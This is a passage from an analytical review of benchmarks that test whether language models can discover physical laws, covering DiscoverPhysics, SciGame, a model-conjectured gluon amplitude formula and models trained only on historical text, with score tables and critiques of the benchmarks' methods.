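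The hard versions differ more from the original laws. Some edits in NewtonBench only change a parameter, as in r^1.5, but others turn a product into a sum or a sine into a tangent. *DiscoverPhysics* is therefore only partly right that NewtonBench changes the parameters of known laws but keeps their general form. GPT-5 found 82.6% of the hard laws when they weren't part of an apparatus, so it can't have relied on changing a single exponent.

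*DiscoverPhysics* goes further by leaving the model to work out what kind of law applies. It has 22 simulated two-dimensional worlds in which particles move under unusual forces. In some, the force fades exponentially with distance or reverses direction at regular intervals. In others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, or space pushes everything in one direction.

In each of up to 16 rounds, the model places test particles, chooses when to measure them, and receives their positions and velocities with a little noise. It can also propose a law and have a program fit the constants. At the end, it submits a short explanation and a Python function that predicts how the particles move.

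The prediction and the explanation are scored separately. The prediction error measures how far the predicted paths of new particles are from their true paths, relative to how much the particles' positions vary. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanation from 0 to 1 using a rubric that a person wrote for that world. In the world with the exponentially fading force, for instance, an answer that describes an ordinary power law gets at most 0.6. To pass a world, a model needs a prediction error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9.

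| Model | Mean explanation score | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
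| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The other four models passed no worlds. Only Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds, and only when one success in five attempts was enough. In a single attempt, it passed about a quarter. The paper's summary reports the result more broadly, as the strongest agents passing half of the worlds.

GPT-5.5 predicted the paths more accurately, while Opus 4.7 explained slightly more of the worlds. After about four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations didn't. *DiscoverPhysics* interprets this as GPT-5.5 settling on a law early and then adjusting that law's constants. Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving up to the last round.

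Many of these worlds have laws that would be strange as descriptions of our universe but are familiar from physics textbooks, such as forces that fade exponentially and two-dimensional gravity, which falls as 1/r. In the world with plain two-dimensional gravity, Opus 4.7 submitted the right law and the standard mathematical reason for it. It still had to work out from the data which textbook idea applied, but it didn't have to invent one.

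### Keeping or dropping a familiar law

Two runs by Opus 4.7 in the world with the reversing force show that the first few experiments can matter a lot. In one, it noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, ran longer experiments to measure the oscillation, and found the correct law within four rounds. In the other, it looked at short times, when the force looks like ordinary two-dimensional gravity. It guessed a 1/r law and then chose even shorter times, when the reversal was undetectable. After five rounds, it confidently submitted the 1/r law.

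In the second run, the model held on to a familiar law without ever collecting contrary evidence, so it had none to ignore. A benchmark that gives every model the same table of data, as LLM-SRBench does, would miss this behavior.

Sometimes the model has the evidence but dismisses it. In the world with invisible particles, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could produce, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 proposed invisible particles in any run. In another world, where the particles belong to three hidden species with different strengths, all ten runs gave every particle the same strength. In one of those runs, Opus 4.7 worked out a model of the differences but then dropped it.

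*DiscoverPhysics* also analyzes the 50 runs on the 11 public worlds in which these two models' predictions weren't accurate enough. Opus 4.7 itself summarized each transcript and then assigned the run one main problem from a fixed list.

| Main problem | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Chose experiments that couldn't tell rival laws apart | 8 | 1 |
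| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs from the fitting program | 2 | 2 |
| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |
| Wrote code that didn't match its explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Wrote code that failed when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |

The last two rows are programming errors and account for 15 of the 50 failures. In one world, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the correct force, but their code went wrong when a particle passed straight through the center. Favoring a familiar law could have contributed to the other 35 failures, though a model may also fail to consider the right kind of law because nothing in its data suggests it. One model assigned these labels by reading its own transcripts and a competitor's, so they are better for finding examples than for measuring how often models favor known laws.

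A correct answer can also lose marks on the explanation score because it looks like a familiar wrong one. One world uses a fractional Laplacian, a generalization of the operator behind ordinary gravity. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law whose predictions were almost perfect, but the judge gave it 0.5 for assuming an ordinary force law and missing the fractional operator. In two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian of order one half produces an inverse-square force. If that is the order this world uses, as the close fit suggests, Qwen3.5 had the right equation and lost marks for not naming the theory behind it.

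## Laws published after a model's training data end

Altered laws are fictional, so they can't show how a model would do with a real law that is new to science. Testing that requires data from a law first published after the model's knowledge cutoff, as in the blind test that Sharlin and Josephson proposed in 2024.

### Old and new laws in SciGame

Yusheng Zhao, Bowei He and colleagues set such a test in *SciGame*, which appeared in October 2026. It has 20 classical laws, such as those for pendulums, springs and radioactive decay, and 24 new ones from 23 papers that journals published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. One of the new laws gives the temperature T, in kelvins, at which davemaoite, a mineral in the Earth's lower mantle, changes its crystal structure under a pressure of P gigapascals:

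T = 533 + 2.4P

Each law also has an altered version. The researchers tested nine models under three conditions: with no data, with four measurements chosen in advance, and with experiments the model requested one at a time. Every task included a description of the system, and half also included a formula combining the original and altered laws. Each model attempted every task three times under each condition.

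An answer meets the looser standard if all its predictions on hidden inputs fall within a set tolerance. The strict standard also requires the exact expression. For tasks with four measurements and no candidate formulas, the paper's text gives average scores under the strict standard of 58.6% on the classical laws and 21.3% on the new ones. On the altered versions, the averages are 0% for the classical laws and 8.9% for the new ones.

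These figures don't quite match the paper's tables. The average on the new laws can't be 21.3%, because no model in the tables scored above 20.8%. The averages below come from the tables.

| Laws | No data, strict | No data, within tolerance | Four measurements, strict | Four measurements, within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, original | 30.0% | 49.1% | 52.4% | 83.5% |
| Classical, altered | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.7% |
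| New, original | 0% | 11.0% | 17.0% | 52.5% |
| New, altered | 0% | 0% | 8.6% | 25.8% |

The models found 30.0% of the classical laws without data, so recall could account for more than half of their strict successes with data. Without data, they found none of the new laws exactly, which suggests that the 17.0% they found with four measurements depended on those measurements.

### Whether familiar laws get in the way

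The researchers conclude that familiarity with a law hurts models' performance when the data contradict it. Models did better on classical laws than on new ones in the original versions, but worse in the altered versions. The looser scores show the same reversal. One would expect this if a model is biased toward Boyle's law but not toward a formula it has never seen.

The comparison isn't clean, however, because the researchers altered the two collections by different methods. For the classical laws they followed NewtonBench in changing exponents and adding interactions. Boyle's law says that the volume of a gas is inversely proportional to its pressure. The list of changes to it has three entries: the exponent goes from −1 to −0.7, a further power of 0.8 applies, and the result is multiplied by

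1 + 0.20u(1 − u)

where u is presumably the added pressure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The altered law appears to combine all three changes. The last factor never exceeds 1.05, so a formula without it could predict the volume to within 5% and still fail the strict standard.

Most of the new laws underwent a simpler change. The researchers replaced an input x, which ranges from a to b, with

a + (x − a)²/(b − a)

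This change keeps the law's values at the ends of the range and shifts all the values between them. For davemaoite, where the pressure runs from 36 to 124, it turns the straight line into a parabola. At a pressure of 80, the original law gives 725 kelvins and the altered one gives 672. Three well-placed measurements determine a parabola, and a fourth can confirm it.

The new laws also tend to have fewer inputs. Twelve of the 24 have only one, compared with one of the 20 classical laws. Four measurements constrain a curve with one input much more than a formula with three or four. Even a model with no bias toward the published laws would therefore struggle with many of the altered classical ones.

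When GPT-6 Astra could gather more data by ordering its own experiments, its within-tolerance score on the altered classical laws rose from 20.0% to 95.0%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 18.3% to 85.0%. Both models could evidently abandon a familiar law once they had enough evidence. GPT-6 Astra's strict score was still only 1.7%, or one success in 60 runs. The researchers report that strong models tended to fit polynomials rather than form hypotheses from physical intuition.

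The strict standard may also reject answers for minor reasons. On the original classical laws, GPT-6 Astra met the tolerance in every run when the prompt included the candidate formulas, but only 81.7% of its answers passed the strict test. Since the prompt included the right form, at least some of the rejected answers probably differed from the reference only in details such as rounding.

The tasks with candidate formulas provide a fairer test of whether familiar laws mislead models. In these tasks, the model receives

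G = (1 − s)g + s·g′

where g is the original law, g′ is the altered one, and the hidden value of s is either 0 or 1. One measurement can settle the matter. If the davemaoite data show 672 kelvins at a pressure of 80, then s must be 1. The arithmetic is equally hard whichever law is true. The table shows the share of answers within tolerance for six of the models, each with four measurements.

| Model | Classical, original | Classical, altered | New, original | New, altered |
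|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 68.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.0% | 45.0% | 55.6% | 36.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96.7% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 86.7% | 40.0% | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 83.3% | 38.3% | 44.4% | 33.3% |

The strongest models chose altered classical laws as reliably as the originals. The other four lost 38 to 50 percentage points on classical laws but only 11 to 25 on new ones. This is the best evidence in *SciGame* that familiar laws mislead some models. These models may have ignored the measurements, or failed at the arithmetic and fallen back on the law they knew.

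On the new laws in their original form, with no candidate formulas, choosing its own experiments hurt GPT-5.6 Terra and helped GPT-6 Astra. Terra's share of answers within tolerance fell from 63.9% with the preset measurements to 26.4% with its own. Astra's rose from 90.3% to 100%, though it sometimes needed many experiments. On the altered new laws, Astra solved 65.3% of tasks with eight preset measurements, but when it chose the experiments itself, it had finished only 30.6% by the eighth.

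### Good explanations with bad equations

Each model also had to explain its law. GPT-6 Astra graded each explanation from 0 to 1 on whether it correctly described how the inputs affect the result, drew a valid consequence, and stayed within the evidence.

GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations of altered new laws scored higher when it chose its own experiments (0.815) than when it was given four preset measurements (0.635), but its equations were worse. When it chose its own experiments, only 5.6% of its answers were within tolerance, compared with 30.6% with the preset measurements, and its strict success rate was 1.4%, or one run in 72.

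This is partly because an explanation can be correct without being precise. A model could correctly say that davemaoite's transition temperature climbs faster at higher pressures in the altered world without having a usable formula. The grading also gives considerable credit for background knowledge. When Terra was given no data, its explanations of the altered new laws scored 0.450, though none of its equations were within tolerance. The explanations are part of the final answer, so they are no better than a reasoning trace as a record of how the model reached its equation.

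### How new the new laws were

*SciGame* describes a strict rule for selecting new laws: the journal version and the first preprint must both have appeared after the model's cutoff. The listed cutoffs run from July 2025 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash to 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's is 1 December 2025, and the three GPT-5.6 models share a cutoff of 16 February 2026. The journal dates fit these cutoffs, but many of the preprints are older:

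- **May 2025, before every listed cutoff:** *Tangential Forces Govern the Viscous-Inertial Transition in Dense Frictional Suspensions* (2025).
- **August 2025, before every cutoff except DeepSeek's:** *Observation of Metal-Insulator and Spectral Phase Transitions in Aubry-André-Harper Models* (2025).
- **January 2026, before the cutoffs of the GPT-5.6 models, both Qwen models and GPT-6 Astra:** Serbyn, Avdoshkin and colleagues (2026), *Eigenstate thermalization in thermal first-order phase transitions*; *From Superradiance to Superabsorption* (2026); *Superradiant Phase is a Finite Size Effect in Two-photon Processes* (2026); *Probing multipolar order in the candidate altermagnet MnF2 through the elastocaloric effect* (2026); *Confinement-induced motion of ciliates* (2026); and *Direct observation of the optical Magnus effect with a trapped ion* (2026).
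- **February and March 2026, before the cutoffs of Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-6 Astra:** *Preparing squeezed, cat and GKP states with parity measurements* (2026); the LHCb collaboration's *First measurement of time-dependent CP violation in the flavor-changing neutral-current decay B0→KS0μ+μ−* (2026); *Universality Emerging in a Universality* (2026); Tabatabaei, Priyadarsi and colleagues (2026), *Long-Lived Mechanically-Detected Molecular Spins for Quantum Sensing*; and Gomonay, Mokrousov and Kläui (2026), *Giant orbital magnetoresistance in the antiferromagnet CoO*.

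At least 13 of the 23 papers were therefore public before GPT-6 Astra's cutoff. A fourteenth appears to have an earlier version from January 2025, *From Weyl Anomaly to Defect Supersymmetric Rényi Entropy and Casimir Energy* (2025). The preprints of two others date from May 2026, after every cutoff: Mailybaev and Thalabard (2026), *Perturbative anomalous exponents from Kolmogorov multipliers*, and Ren and Li (2026), *Loss-induced quantum nonreciprocity and entanglement in superconducting qubits*.

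This weakens the date filter more than it weakens the results, because a model may not have been trained on a public preprint, or may not recall it. The test without data checks for recall more directly, and no model produced the exact expression of any new law in that test. However, GPT-6 Astra's formulas were within tolerance in 23.6% of runs without data, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 22.2%. These models may have recalled something from the preprints or derived the formulas from older theory. For example, the new law for localization in a quasiperiodic system has no constants to fit, so a model could derive it from the description and existing theory.

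*SciGame* also compares success on altered new laws with the date each source became public. GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks from papers released up to September 2026 than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did, which the researchers take as a sign that the strongest models generalize. But GPT-6 Astra does better than the others on many of *SciGame*'s tasks, so this comparison provides little evidence about the role of memory.

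Even a complete record of preprints would miss some earlier disclosures, because scientists often present results in talks, theses and posters before they release a paper. The model's stated cutoff may also be wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the cutoffs developers report can differ from the effective ones.

A date filter also can't exclude new laws built from old parts. The LHCb paper is about B mesons, short-lived particles that can decay differently from their antiparticles. *SciGame* uses its result for how this difference changes with time t:

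A(t) = 0.82 sin(0.507t) + 0.13 cos(0.507t)

The sizes of the sine and cosine terms depend on two parameters, S and C. *Measurement of the time-dependent CP asymmetry in B0 → J/ψ KS0 decays* (2012) reports values for the same two parameters in another decay of the same particle. The 2026 measurement was new, but a model could recall the equation's form and need the data only to find the constants.

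The law for suspensions, which are mixtures of particles and liquid, is a less complete example. It contains the factor 1 + 0.1·St, where the Stokes number St compares the effects of inertia and viscosity. The two terms are equal when St is 10, and *Viscous-inertial transition in dense granular suspension* (2022) had already placed the change from viscous to inertial flow at that value. Similarly, *Exact Results for the Ericson Transition in Stochastic Quantum Scattering* (2025) covered the subject of one of the March 2026 preprints a year earlier.

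Other new laws are so simple that finding their form is hardly a discovery. The davemaoite law is a straight line, and in the cobalt oxide (CoO) law a quantity stays at 0.32% regardless of layer thickness. The average strict score on altered new laws is 8.6%, or about six of 72 runs, which a model could reach by solving just two simple laws every time.

### A formula for gluons

A model can also pass a blind test by proposing a formula that scientists hadn't yet found. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues credited OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with such a formula in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (February 2026).

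Gluons are particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To predict how they scatter, physicists calculate an amplitude, which gives the probability of each outcome. Each gluon has a positive or negative helicity, which describes its spin relative to its direction of motion. Physicists often presumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude was zero when exactly one gluon had negative helicity. Guevara and colleagues showed that the standard argument fails if the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This alignment can happen in a mathematical space with two dimensions of time, but not in ordinary space-time.

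They worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons. For four, leaving out some standard factors, the result is

A₁₂₃₄ = ½(sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄)

Each sg is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons in its label. The amplitude can therefore only be 1, −1 or 0. With six gluons, the expression already has 32 terms. But when the negative-helicity gluon decays into all the others, each expression reduces to a product of simple factors, and the number of factors is two less than the number of gluons. That pattern suggests a formula for any number of gluons.

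Guevara and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured this formula and that an internal OpenAI model then proved it. The researchers checked the formula by hand with a standard method for building large amplitudes from smaller ones, and confirmed that it satisfied several known rules.

Here the small cases serve as data, and the model had to find an expression that extended them. It is unlikely to have recalled the whole formula, because physicists had mostly assumed there was nothing to calculate. The result is therefore better evidence of inference than a score on *SciGame*, where a law may be an old form with new constants.

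Physicists had used this approach before. *New QCD Results from String Theory* describes how they guessed a related formula for any number of gluons, starting from the five-gluon case. They modeled their guess on an earlier formula by Parke and Taylor, which Berends and Giele later proved. GPT-5.2 Pro could have learned from such examples what kind of pattern to look for.

*Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) says that physicists had already conjectured that the amplitude was nonzero for certain special momenta, and that Guevara and colleagues confirmed this. Guevara and colleagues cite a related observation by Edward Witten. Both comments are about where the amplitude is nonzero, and neither identifies an earlier version of the general formula.

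The model's share of the work is less clear. The introduction credits GPT-5.2 Pro with the conjecture, but the outline says that "we" simplified the cases up to six gluons, an important step towards it. Two of the named physicists have OpenAI affiliations or write on its behalf. This is also a single published success, with no count of failed attempts on similar problems. A program that searched for products matching the small cases might also have found the formula.

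### Models trained only on old text

Researchers could use famous discoveries as blind tests for a model trained only on text that predates them. For example, they could give a model with a cutoff of 1899 the measurements of heat radiation that Max Planck explained with his formula in 1900. A modern model can't be tested this way because its training data contain Planck's formula many times.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that neither prompting modern models to pretend they are living in the past nor training them further on old texts made them fully convincing. It concludes that only training from scratch on period text can guarantee that a model avoids anachronism, and leaves open whether such a model could reason as well as a modern one.

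Several models of this kind now exist. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Others include GPT-1900, Talkie-1930 and Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult because scanned books contain library stamps and notes from later editors, and the examples that teach a model to answer questions often come from a modern model. Luo and colleagues removed as much modern material as they could and used almost only words from the historical source in the training answers. They report that Talkie-1930, despite its cutoff, correctly identified who was US president in 1936. A model that accidentally learned about later politics may also have learned later physics.

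These models are also weak. Luo and colleagues compared them with the modern Qwen3-4B on two sets of school science questions, most with four possible answers.

| Model | Training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | Up to 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

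On the harder questions, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM did about as well as guessing. Some questions may use ideas or words from after the models' cutoffs, but models that score this low are unlikely to be able to work out a law from measurements. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, found a similar weakness in the conversational version of Talkie-1930, which scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a historical model failed to find Planck's formula, the most likely explanation would be that it wasn't capable enough.

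*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can produce physics later than its training texts, though it involves a change of theory, not an equation. It used a small model (110 million parameters) trained on texts that placed the Earth at the center of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements about the Earth moving, but a version without the extra training on geocentric astronomy produced more of them. The paper concludes that the results don't show a model reasoning its way to a Sun-centered system.
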